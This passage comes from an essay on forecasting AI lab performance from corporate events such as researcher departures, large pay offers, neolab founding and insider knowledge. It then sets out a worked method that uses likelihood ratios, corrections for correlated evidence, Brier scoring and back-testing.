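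The departures from Google in 2026 deserve more weight than that because they included everyone who had been leading Gemini, but they should still count as one piece of evidence. The people who left had watched the same events and had probably discussed them, so multiplying a separate ratio for each person would repeat the mistake forecasters made with the three self-driving exits. A ratio of 1.5 for the whole group seems fair.

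Some details should raise or lower that figure. A group that leaves together, as Anthropic's founders did, takes more with it than the same people leaving separately for different labs. The destination also matters. Thinking Machines, for example, had less computing power than OpenAI for its first year and a half. Losing the person who directed pretraining probably hurts a lab's next model more than losing a more famous researcher who had moved on to other work.

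A fair test of how the departures affect Google needs a model that the departed leaders did not help build. One such test is whether a Google model with a knowledge cutoff after August 2026 will take first place on Artificial Analysis's index by the end of 2027. Google took first place three times in the year to October 2026, which supports a starting estimate of about 80%, or odds of failure of 0.25. Multiplying those odds by a ratio of 1.5 to account for the departures gives 0.375, which lowers Google's chance of success to about 73%.

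## What pay offers and resignations say about insiders' expectations

Researchers' decisions to join or leave a lab may reveal what they expect. Staff at frontier labs can use models months before the public does, so outsiders look for hints in their behavior. Economists call this approach revealed preference, which means inferring what people want or believe from choices that require them to give something up, and giving less weight to what they say. Commentators often take enormous pay offers to mean that labs think a breakthrough is near, and resignations to mean that the people leaving doubt it.

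### What Meta offered

In the summer of 2025 Meta hired Trapit Bansal, who had worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, for a reported $100 million. Its largest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines. The Wall Street Journal reported, according to Gizmodo, that the package could have been worth $1.5 billion over six years, depending on bonuses and Meta's share price. A Meta spokesperson called the report "inaccurate and ridiculous." Tulloch turned the offer down, then joined Meta in October 2025. The terms are not public, according to NewsNation's *Meta hires AI researcher after earlier $1.5B offer was rejected, disputed*.

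Outsiders should treat reported pay figures as upper limits. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* notes that Meta has denied a Wired report of packages worth up to $300 million over four years. Employees may also leave before they collect the full amount. Tulloch left Meta after eleven months, and someone who did that with the reported $1.5 billion offer would have collected about 15% of it if Meta paid in equal instalments.

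### Does high pay mean a breakthrough is near?

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, thinks the largest technology companies will pay any price for talent because they believe they must win the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, according to TBPN Digest's *Sequoia's David Cahn on the AI talent arms race* (2025). The argument has some force. A $100 million offer is stronger evidence of an executive's beliefs than talk about AGI, and the executives who approve the offers can see unreleased models. A company that expected slow progress could wait and copy its rivals' methods once they became common knowledge, instead of bidding for talent.

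But a prize can be worth pursuing even if it is far off, and Cahn was unsure whether the companies had judged the odds well or had caught the mood of an arms race. The offers are also small next to what the same companies spend on computing power. TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* reports that Alphabet now forecasts capital spending of $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026, up from its first forecast of $175 billion to $185 billion. A researcher who saved 0.1% of that would be worth about $200 million a year.

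Meta spends less, so its researchers have to save a larger share of that spending to cover their pay. It planned $66 billion to $72 billion of capital spending for 2025. The offer reported for Tulloch was at most $250 million a year, which is 0.36% of the midpoint of that range and 0.2% of the midpoint of Meta's 2026 range. Bansal's $100 million, if Meta spread it over four years, is less than 0.04% of the 2025 midpoint.

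Andrew Ng argues in *Why Meta Is Paying AI Engineers $100M* (2025) that a company can pay its few specialists extremely well when most of its money goes to equipment. Ng, who once led a team that scaled up AI, used to build spreadsheets that divided a budget between salaries and chips, and the best split has since moved a long way toward chips. Netflix, which expected to spend $18 billion on content that year, can pay its 14,000 employees above the market rate for a similar reason, while a manufacturer with a million workers cannot. Siegler, a technology writer, quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that a company about to spend hundreds of billions on computing should do whatever it takes to get the best 50 or 70 researchers. Seventy people at $100 million each over four years would cost $1.75 billion a year, about 2.5% of Meta's capital spending for 2025.

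No researcher influences all of Alphabet's planned spending. Servers account for only about 60% of it (S&P Global, 2026), and many of those servers answer customers' requests. If one researcher affects only a tenth of the budget, the part that pays for training and experiments, they would have to save 1% of that $20 billion to be worth $200 million. That is harder, but still believable for someone who decides which very large experiments a lab runs.

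Small differences in skill can also produce huge differences in pay. The economist Sherwin Rosen noticed that this happens when one person's work reaches a very large market and extra people can't make up for slightly lower quality. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) applies his idea to an imagined lab with enough computing power for ten large experiments at once. A very good researcher gets a useful insight from two of them, and the best researcher from three. Hiring more very good researchers barely helps, because they end up with the same two insights. If the third insight improves a product with a billion users, the lab will pay a great deal for it. Epoch AI expects top pay to keep rising simply because more people will use AI more heavily, so a record offer next year wouldn't necessarily signal a breakthrough.

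Capital spending is itself a bet on AI, so the compute explanation leaves open why companies are spending so much. Part of the reason is ordinary demand. Google's cloud revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about double that of a year earlier, and S&P Global reports that the company was renting outside capacity because it didn't have enough. To the extent that the spending reflects optimism about future models, a forecaster who has already counted it shouldn't count the salaries as further evidence. Both follow from the same decision, much as the three self-driving exits followed from the same long wait.

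### Patterns that would separate the two explanations

Several observations would be more likely under one explanation than the other:

- **Pay compared with spending.** If computing budgets explain the offers, pay should rise and fall with capital spending. A sharp rise in offers at a lab whose spending plans had not changed would be better evidence of a belief in something imminent. So far the two have risen together, and Meta's planned spending nearly doubled the year after its hiring campaign.
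- **The length of the contract.** A lab that expected AI to take over most research within two years would have little reason to buy six years of a person's time. The offer reported for Tulloch ran for six years, and Decart's founders have committed to five at Amazon. This is only modest evidence, since companies also spread out payments to stop people leaving.
- **Who gets the money.** If several labs suddenly bid for specialists in one method while pay for everyone else stayed flat, they probably think that method is about to work. Checking this would take figures on pay by specialty, which labs keep private.
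- **Who is bidding.** Meta made its famous offers just after Llama 4 had disappointed. A company with a breakthrough in hand would more naturally pay to keep its own people than to recruit everybody else's.

For now, the offers deserve a likelihood ratio only slightly above 1. If 90% of rich labs that expected a breakthrough within two years would make such offers, and 75% of those that expected steady progress would too, the ratio is 1.2. That raises a 20% estimate that a lab expects a breakthrough to 23%. The lab could also be wrong about whether a breakthrough is coming.

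### Does leaving mean doubt?

In August 2024, John Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic, a product chief quit and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took a long leave. Sceptics read these departures as a sign that AGI was not close. Tangermann's *Why Are OpenAI's Most Prominent Employees Leaving?* quotes the AI developer Benjamin de Kraker, who asked why prominent people would keep leaving a company on the verge of AGI. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the industry, wrote that the departures "would be inconceivable if AGI or even just major profitability were close." The strongest version of the argument is that employees with shares in a company about to build the most valuable technology in history have strong reasons to stay, both for the money and to be part of it. Because they also know more than outsiders, those who leave anyway must, on this argument, have seen something disappointing.

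Marcus also predicted that investors would lose confidence and valuations would fall. Two months later, investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion, up from about $86 billion early in the year.

The timing of OpenAI's next advance is more damaging to the argument. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and Buck Shlegeris writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that it had kept the work secret for ten months. Sutskever, Leike and Schulman left during those months. Sutskever, whom OpenAI credits on o1, can hardly have left because the company had no advance coming.

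What the people who left said and did also suggests that they didn't doubt AI progress. The Decoder notes that most of them stayed in AI, and that Schulman had said before leaving that AGI might be possible in two to three years. Resigning reflects a view of the lab, not necessarily of how fast the field is advancing.

### Motives that look alike from outside

A resignation post and a new job title are usually all that outsiders get, and at least four motives fit them.

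Money is the simplest explanation for a resignation. When a group of Thinking Machines staff went back to OpenAI in January 2026, a former OpenAI researcher in touch with them told Fortune (2026) that the moves had "more to do with money than otherwise." Large companies were offering stock that employees could sell within months, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both talking about going public. A younger lab could not match this.

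Others leave with a new idea. Miles Wang left OpenAI in July 2026 to start a company that would use AI to discover drugs, and was in talks to raise $200 million at a $2 billion valuation (Dina, 2026, *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup*). The company had neither a name nor a product. Starting it only makes sense for someone who expects AI to become good at research.

People who object on safety grounds often expect faster progress than their colleagues do. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly, and he thought the company was "fairly close" to AGI, according to Tech.co's *Half of OpenAI's Safety Team Quit as Concerns Over AGI Mount*. He told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety there remained by that August.

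Conflict can also lead people to leave. Sutskever took part in the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, and left six months later to found a company devoted to safe superintelligence. His departure probably involved conflict, safety and a new idea. Some departures have no stated reason. Albergotti, for example, could not establish why Tulloch left Meta.

Because researchers leave for so many reasons, a forecaster can infer very little about their beliefs from the number of departures. Suppose 60 of a lab's 100 researchers expect AGI within a few years and 40 do not. If a tenth of each group leaves in a year, the six believers and four doubters who leave are, as a group, exactly as optimistic as those who stay. Departures are evidence of belief only if one group leaves at a higher rate, and nobody outside the lab knows the rates.

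### What the new labs show

What people do after they leave is a better reason for doubt. Many start "neolabs," companies that raise large sums for long-term AI research before they have anything to sell. Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* reports that a large subset of top researchers think models like ChatGPT and Claude have hit a dead end, which the leading labs dispute. Sutskever has said that AI is returning to an "age of research" after five years of scaling. Someone who thought the existing method would reach AGI by 2028 would be unlikely to start a slow search for another one.

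Estimates of the number of neolabs and their funding differ by about a factor of four. Akshita Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's count of 29 labs founded in two years, with $23 billion raised. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product. The venture firm Leonis Capital counts 119 labs and $94.3 billion since 2024, according to 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), a Chinese account of its report. Both estimates come to about $790 million per lab.

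Founding a lab is no great sacrifice when that much money is on offer. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion before it had a product, and a founder whose research disappoints may still be able to sell the team through a license-and-hire deal. A researcher with only mild doubts about the big labs, or none, could reasonably take the money. The valuations don't show that informed investors share the founders' doubts, either. Leonis Capital compares pricing a neolab to auctioning its staff. Investors look at who founded it, who has agreed to join and who else wants to invest, and enthusiasm in one round helps justify the price in the next. Biotechnology investors also fund years of research before any revenue, but clinical trials give them a result at each stage, and neolabs have no similar checkpoints.

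The problems founders choose to work on are more informative than the number of founders. If they start a lab to pursue an alternative to today's models, as Flapping Airplanes did with its new idea for training, that is some evidence that they think the standard approach will stall. Starting a lab to apply today's models to chemistry or drug design is, if anything, evidence that they think it won't. The doubters' case has also weakened since Mint's article appeared in January 2026, because METR later assessed Anthropic's models and found that they had been improving at nearly twice the earlier rate.

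### Jacob Coxon

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, publicly resigned. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." In a later WIRED interview that Singh quotes, Coxon said the consensus was that the next year or two would be "crunch time for humanity." Marcus's rule would count this resignation as evidence against rapid progress, even though Coxon plainly expected rapid progress.

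Coxon gave up equity by resigning, which makes his warning more credible than an executive's. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. A warning that AI is dangerously powerful can also serve as advertising, and Coxon no longer stood to gain from advertising Anthropic. He still owned OpenAI shares, however, so he had some remaining financial interest.

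The response from people who stayed is just as useful. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote the next day that Coxon was correct, and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* observes that the two made opposite decisions about the same danger. Coxon thought that working at a lab was no longer defensible, while Hubinger evidently thought it still was. The evidence about their expectations is therefore in their statements, since a forecaster who knew only that one resigned and the other stayed would have guessed, wrongly, that they disagreed about AI.

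The size of a resignation post's audience adds no evidence about what insiders expect. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, against 6.1 million for Leike's similar post in 2024 and about a million for one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes much of the difference to voters having turned against data centres in the meantime and to wide repetition making a claim seem more plausible.

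Coxon's warning gives forecasters evidence of a belief shared among researchers, but no new technical fact. Coxon rejects the label of whistleblower and, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, claims only to have said in public what researchers say in private. Much of that belief was already public in July, when more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. These employees read the same papers and talk to one another, and people who expect AI to matter enormously are more likely to join a lab. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than 1,100 independent opinions would be.

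### How much insiders know

All of these inferences depend on insiders knowing something outsiders don't. Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, has tried to estimate the size of this advantage by comparing a job at a frontier lab, with access to its private information, to a crystal ball that shows everything an outsider will know some months from now. Shlegeris's median guess is that the ball would have to see 2.5 months ahead to be as useful as the job for making AI go well. The AI company staff whom Shlegeris asked gave similar answers, though nobody has surveyed them properly.

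The number is small because employees' advantage varies by subject. They know much more than outsiders about how their own lab trains models to behave, which Shlegeris considers the most important gap. They know somewhat more about what the next model can do. For instance, OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. On algorithms the gap has usually been smaller still, because models that anyone can download are not far behind the secret ones. One of the exceptions would have been valuable to a forecaster. OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to balance a model's size against the amount of text it learns from, before Google DeepMind published them.

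An employee also learns little about rival labs, so a resignation is limited evidence about which lab will lead. And insiders can misjudge their own products, as when the public reaction to ChatGPT surprised the people who built it.

Shlegeris is an outsider who hears plenty of gossip, so the gap for an ordinary forecaster is wider than 2.5 months. It has probably grown since Shlegeris wrote, when Anthropic was still withholding Mythos. Shlegeris expected the gap to widen if one company's AI began to speed up its research and rivals could no longer force it to release models quickly. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now have unreleased models well ahead of their public ones. At the pace METR found at Anthropic, 2.5 months of foresight covers progress that used to take almost five months.

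Insiders' advantage of a few months matters a great deal for near-term forecasts but hardly at all for distant ones. An employee may have already used the model that will top an index next spring, so what they do with shares or job offers deserves attention. For a question about 2030, the same employee is relying mostly on public evidence and personal judgement. Coxon's "year or two" falls between these horizons, and most of that period lies beyond what anyone at Anthropic could have seen in September.

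A survey would measure insiders' forecasting advantage better than resignations do. Lab employees and outside forecasters could predict the top score on the Epoch index three, twelve and twenty-four months ahead, anonymously and on the same day. If Shlegeris is about right, the employees should be clearly more accurate at three months but barely more accurate at twenty-four.

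## Combining the evidence into a forecast and scoring it

Corporate events usually justify only small changes to a forecast. They also tend to arrive in groups, and a forecaster who multiplies them together carelessly can end up far more confident than the evidence allows. A fixed procedure helps to prevent this:

1. Write a question with a date and a test that anyone can apply.
2. Take a base rate from comparable cases.
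3. Adjust it to the lab's position on direct measures.
4. Give each corporate event a likelihood ratio.
5. Correct the ratios of events that share a cause.
6. Record the forecast, and score it when the date arrives.

The example below forecasts whether an invented second-tier lab will be within three months of the best public model in a year's time. A second-tier lab is one whose best public model is well behind the leaders'. The example's numbers are all illustrative.

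### Writing a question that others can settle

Labs release models weeks or months apart, so a lagging lab's model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier leading model, and "three months behind" can mean different things. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* lists three ways to measure the gap. Forecasters can count from the release of the leading model that scored just above the lagging one, which makes the gap look too short, or from the one that scored just below it, which makes the gap look too long. They can also fit smooth curves to both sets of scores and compare the curves.

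The estimate of Meta's lag depends on which model Muse Spark is compared with. Meta released Muse Spark on April 8, 2026, and Epoch AI gives it a score of 155.11 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Meta was about two months behind if measured against the leading models just above it, which date from February 5, and about four months behind if measured against the one just below it, GPT-5.2 Pro, which dates from December 11, 2025.

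scaling01 prefers the curves, but two people can fit different curves to the same scores. For a question that strangers have to settle, it is simpler to count from the model just above, which leads to this wording: "On December 5, 2027, will the lab's best public model score at least as high on the Epoch Capabilities Index as the best public model did on September 5, 2027?"

The exact date still matters. Muse Spark would have passed this kind of test on its release day, when the score to match was GPT-5.2 Pro's 154.19. A month later it would have failed, because the score to match had risen to the 155.89 that GPT-5.3 Codex reached in February, and Meta released nothing new until July. Asking the same question at the end of each quarter makes the result depend less on release dates.

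The question must also name who does the scoring. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 a score of 147, but o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's version of the same index. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Muse Spark scored 52 on a different index at launch, while its *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) reports a score of 43 for the same model in August. Artificial Analysis had changed its index in June, so a forecaster should save the scores on the day of the forecast.

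Measurement error limits how precisely a forecasting question can be resolved, however it is worded. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Muse Spark runs from 151 to 164. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months, which suggests that the leaders gain about two points a month. The 13-point range for Muse Spark therefore covers about six months of progress, twice the gap in the question.

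### The base rate and the lab's own record

The base rate should come from labs in a similar position, such as every lab that was six to nine months behind the best model at some point since 2023. If the forecaster finds 20 such cases, and in 3 of them the lab was within three months of the best model a year later, the base rate is 15%, or odds of 0.176.

The base rate can vary a lot with the period used to calculate it. A rate taken only from the summer of 2026, when several labs were close together near the top of the rankings, would probably be too high, so using every year with available scores is safer.

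The forecaster considers direct measures before corporate events because a lab's scores already reflect much of what its staff and chips have achieved. For example, a forecaster who began with Google's resignations in the summer of 2026 would probably have placed the company too low in October. The invented lab's gap has been steady over the past year, so the 15% stays unchanged. If the gap had shrunk from nine months to six, the forecaster would need to raise that figure.

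It also helps to write down the base rate before reading the news. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes forecasting software in which a language model sets the starting probability without being given the evidence. If the model had the evidence first, the same facts would count twice, once in the starting probability and again in the ratios.

### A likelihood ratio for each event

Now suppose the lab hires a large group of researchers from rivals, doubles its computing power, and announces a roadmap with a date for matching the leaders. The table shows how common the forecaster thinks each event is.

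| Event | Labs that catch up | Labs that do not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large hires | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Doubled compute | 50% | 25% | 2 |
| Announced roadmap | 60% | 50% | 1.2 |

The hires get the same ratio as the illustrative license-and-hire deal, and the roadmap gets the lowest because a company can easily announce a date. Multiplying the three ratios gives 3.6, which raises the odds from 0.176 to 0.635, or a probability of 39%.

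Each event should add something that the starting probability does not already include. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, AuditForecast, that makes a language model explain in writing what each factor adds. One of its questions was whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on May 19, 2026. A standard model of price movements gave 24%. The system then applied ratios of 0.85 for weak stock futures, 0.78 for the shares' repeated failure to stay above $300, and 1.12 for strong earnings, and ended at 19%. The shares closed below $300. The written record lets a critic challenge one number without disputing the whole forecast.

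Cao and colleagues also had a language model compare the system's ratios for stock prices with what later happened. The ratios were in the right direction 73% of the time and about the right size 66% of the time. Those of the wrong size were much more often too large than too small. Anyone who sets ratios for AI deals has far less data to work with and is likely to make them too large as well.

### Events that share a cause

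Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the events are independent once the outcome is known. Among labs that catch up, those that hire heavily would have to be as likely as the others to double their compute, and the same would have to hold among labs that do not catch up. In practice, heavy hiring and compute growth often follow from one decision to spend more on AI. For example, Fortune (2026) reports that Meta's hiring campaign and its spending on computing infrastructure were part of the same AI drive.

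*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), a study that combines many indicators of consciousness, compares this problem to buying two newspapers that took their stories from the same wire report. The second newspaper adds a little, but less than independent reporting would. In experiments, the economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann (2019, cited in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, 2026) found that many participants treated overlapping reports as separate.

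The correction requires an estimate of how often the two events happen together. Suppose that 44% of the labs that catch up both hired heavily and doubled their compute, compared with 20% of the other labs. The joint ratio is 0.44 ÷ 0.20 = 2.2, although the separate ratios multiply to 3. Among labs that doubled their compute, 88% of those that catch up also hired heavily (44 of every 50), compared with 80% of those that don't (20 of every 25). Once the forecaster knows about the compute, the ratio for the hires is therefore only 0.88 ÷ 0.80 = 1.1.

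The roadmap partly follows from the same decision, because a company that has just raised its budget wants to tell investors what the money will buy. The forecaster therefore cuts the roadmap's ratio from 1.2 to 1.1. The combined ratio is 2.2 × 1.1 = 2.42, which gives odds of 0.427 and a probability of 30%.

Nobody has the data to measure the overlap for AI labs, so the 2.2 is a judgement. A forecaster can still find a sensible range for it. Treating the three events as a single piece of evidence and using only the strongest ratio gives 26%, while treating them as fully independent gives 39%. Chen and colleagues' software groups evidence that comes from a common source and keeps one item from each group, which avoids guessing the overlap but can discard useful information.

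The forecaster should also remove each event in turn and recalculate, as the same software does. Removing either the hires or the roadmap lowers the forecast from 30% to 28%. Removing the compute lowers it to 23%, because its larger ratio is lost, even though the hires regain their full ratio of 1.5. The forecast depends most on the compute, so it is worth checking whether the lab's new chips have arrived.

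### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The score for several questions is the average of their individual scores.

| Forecast | Score if the lab catches up | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 15%, ignoring corporate events | 0.72 | 0.02 |
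| 30%, corrected for shared causes | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 39%, uncorrected | 0.37 | 0.15 |

The uncorrected forecast scores best if the lab catches up, but that would not show that the correction was wrong. Over many such questions, 30% scores better than 39% if labs in this position catch up less than 34.5% of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts. Forecasters also expect their best Brier score, where lower is better, when they report what they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 30% expects to score 0.210 by forecasting 30% and 0.218 by forecasting 39%.

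That difference is only 0.008 per question, and luck moves the score on any one question by far more. If the true rate is 30%, a forecaster would need about 400 independent questions to clearly distinguish the corrected forecast's advantage from chance. Asking about ten labs every quarter produces 40 questions a year, so this would take ten years. It would take longer in practice because the questions aren't independent, since one big release by the leader can put every other lab more than three months behind at once.

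Larger errors take far fewer questions to detect. If the corporate events had no predictive value and the true rate was 15%, about 35 independent questions would be enough to show that the 39% forecasts were too high. A forecaster should therefore always record the forecast made without corporate events next to the one that uses them.

The record should also keep each kind of evidence separate. In a forecast of which lab would lead in 2026, FutureSearch listed Google and xAI first and OpenAI and Anthropic last for computing power, but listed Anthropic and OpenAI first for talent. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on the Epoch index in October 2026, so talent was the better guide this time. One case is not enough to change the ratios, but a forecaster could learn from years of such records which kinds of evidence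 deserve more weight.

### When more indicators make forecasts worse

In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) tested whether more evidence gives a better forecast, using data on electronic components. They collected about 1.74 million product records from two distributors' catalogues and followed 204 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each capability, they tried to predict whether the level reached by the top 1% of products would exceed its previous best by more than 26% in a given year.

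They compared two statistical models. One used four facts about a capability's history: two measures of recent improvement, the time since its last big advance, and its current level. The other added twenty facts about the products on the market, covering competition between manufacturers, the number of products, advances in related capabilities and the progress of products below the leaders. They trained each model only on years before the one it was forecasting. Each model made 2,393 predictions for the years 2005 to 2023, and the advance happened in 262 of these cases.

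The extra indicators made the forecasts worse. In 15 of the 19 test years, the larger model was worse at ranking the capabilities that would advance above those that would not. Its Brier score was 0.1048, against 0.0980 for the smaller model. It was also overconfident whenever it gave a fairly high probability:

| Larger model's forecast | Number of predictions | Average forecast | Share that advanced |
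|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 30% | 122 | 24.0% | 10.7% |
| 30% to 40% | 40 | 34.6% | 10.0% |

About 10.9% of all the cases were advances, so the capabilities that the larger model favoured were no more likely to advance than average. Forecasting 10.9% every time would have scored 0.0975, slightly better than both models, although nobody in 2005 could have known that rate.

The larger model did worse partly because the data were sparse. There were only four advances in 2009, and in 2016 nearly a third of the values for the added indicators were missing. But the larger model was still worse on average when M'Hamdi and Jeong left out both years, and when they used a different type of statistical model.

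The study is only partly relevant to corporate events. Its indicators describe components already on sale, whereas hiring and spending on chips happen before the results and so might predict advances better. A forecaster therefore can't use the study to decide what ratio to give a hiring campaign. Adding plausible indicators when successes are rare is also a danger in forecasting AI, and probably a greater one. M'Hamdi and Jeong's models got their weights wrong even though they could learn them from past advances. A forecaster of AI labs has about ten labs and a few years of scores, and has to choose the weights by judgement.

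A smaller test of AI forecasting supports the same conclusion. Cao and colleagues ran their system with and without a check that merges factors sharing a cause. On questions where the check merged factors, the system used an average of 1.12 factors with the check and 2.62 without it. Removing the check also moved forecasts further from the starting probability and worsened the Brier score from 0.088 to 0.104. The comparison appears to cover only about 16 questions, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size.

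The practical response is to use few events and keep their ratios close to 1, perhaps by taking the square root of the combined ratio. In the example, 2.42 becomes 1.56, and the forecast falls from 30% to 22%. If the forecaster records both forecasts, later scores will show whether the original ratios were too large.

### Back-testing on past deals

Forecasts about next year take a year to score, and there are few old ones to learn from. In 2020, the experts Gruetzemacher and colleagues consulted put checking past forecasts among their highest priorities. Six years later, Sarma and colleagues still found that the field lacked resolved forecasts for testing calibration, meaning whether events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. A back-test produces results faster because it applies a method to past cases, using only what people knew at the time.

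A back-test should start with a complete list of deals from some period, including those that led nowhere. Google bought eight robotics companies in 2013, and a fair test would include all eight, though most people remember only Boston Dynamics. Using only famous cases can inflate the success rate. Suppose 100 deals produced 20 technologies that the buyers went on to use, and reporters still write about 15 of those successes and 10 of the 80 failures. A list made from press coverage would give a success rate of 60% (15 of 25), when the true rate is 20%. The back-test also needs similar startups that got no deal, for comparison.

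Failures can also disappear from the record. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a company that shuts down. Reporters write less about it afterwards, so test questions drawn from later news will include fewer about it. The paper recommends using only questions for which every possible answer could be checked today. For a deal, a suitable question is whether the buyer's product documentation named the technology within three years, because a search of the documentation can establish a "no" as well as a "yes".

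The choice of question can also give away the answer. Hardly anyone in early 2026 would have thought to ask whether both remaining Gemini co-leads would leave Google on the same day in August. A fairer question would cover departures of leaders at every major lab over the whole year.

The forecaster should use documents and scores that existed at the forecast date. A back-test set in April 2026, for example, should use Muse Spark's original score of 52, not the later 43. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* shows that later information can get past search engines' date filters, so archived copies of pages are safer than a filtered search.

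The forecaster's own hindsight is harder to remove. Someone who knows that DeepMind went on to build AlphaFold will find it hard to give Google's 2014 purchase of the company a modest ratio. It helps to have people who don't know the cases set the ratios, or to remove the companies' names from the documents.

Language models have the same problem, but their training data ends at a known date. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) separates questions settled before that date, whose answers a model may have memorized, from those settled later. It estimates how much memorization raises the model's score, adjusting for question difficulty, and corrects for it. A model whose training data ends in April 2026 can therefore be fairly back-tested on a deal whose outcome came later that year, provided it can't search for the answer, but not on the DeepMind purchase.

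Hindsight can affect even a careful design. M'Hamdi and Jeong trained their models only on earlier years, but they chose the capabilities by looking at the whole record and kept only those that had changed by at least 41% over time. This excluded capabilities that never improved much, so advances were probably more common in the sample than among components in general. A back-test of AI labs would make a similar mistake if it included only the labs that are still competing today.

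### Common errors and their signs

| Error | How it shows itself |
|---|---|
| The question is vague | Two people with the same scores disagree about whether the event happened |
| The index changed | A model's score moves although nobody changed the model |
| The base rate comes from an unusual period | Adding or removing one year changes it sharply |
| The starting probability already includes the event | The reason given for a ratio repeats a fact behind the base rate |
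| The ratio considers only successes | The forecaster has no figure for how often the event happens to labs or startups that fail |
| Events that share a cause count separately | The forecast rises with every news story about one spending decision |
| The ratios are too large | Events given a 35% chance happen about 10% of the time |
| There are too many indicators | Forecasts with corporate events score worse than forecasts without them |
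| The back-test uses only famous deals | Its success rate is far higher than the rate for a complete list |
| Hindsight enters the back-test | The method does much better on past cases than on new questions |
| One result changes the method | The forecaster raises or lowers every ratio after a single surprise |
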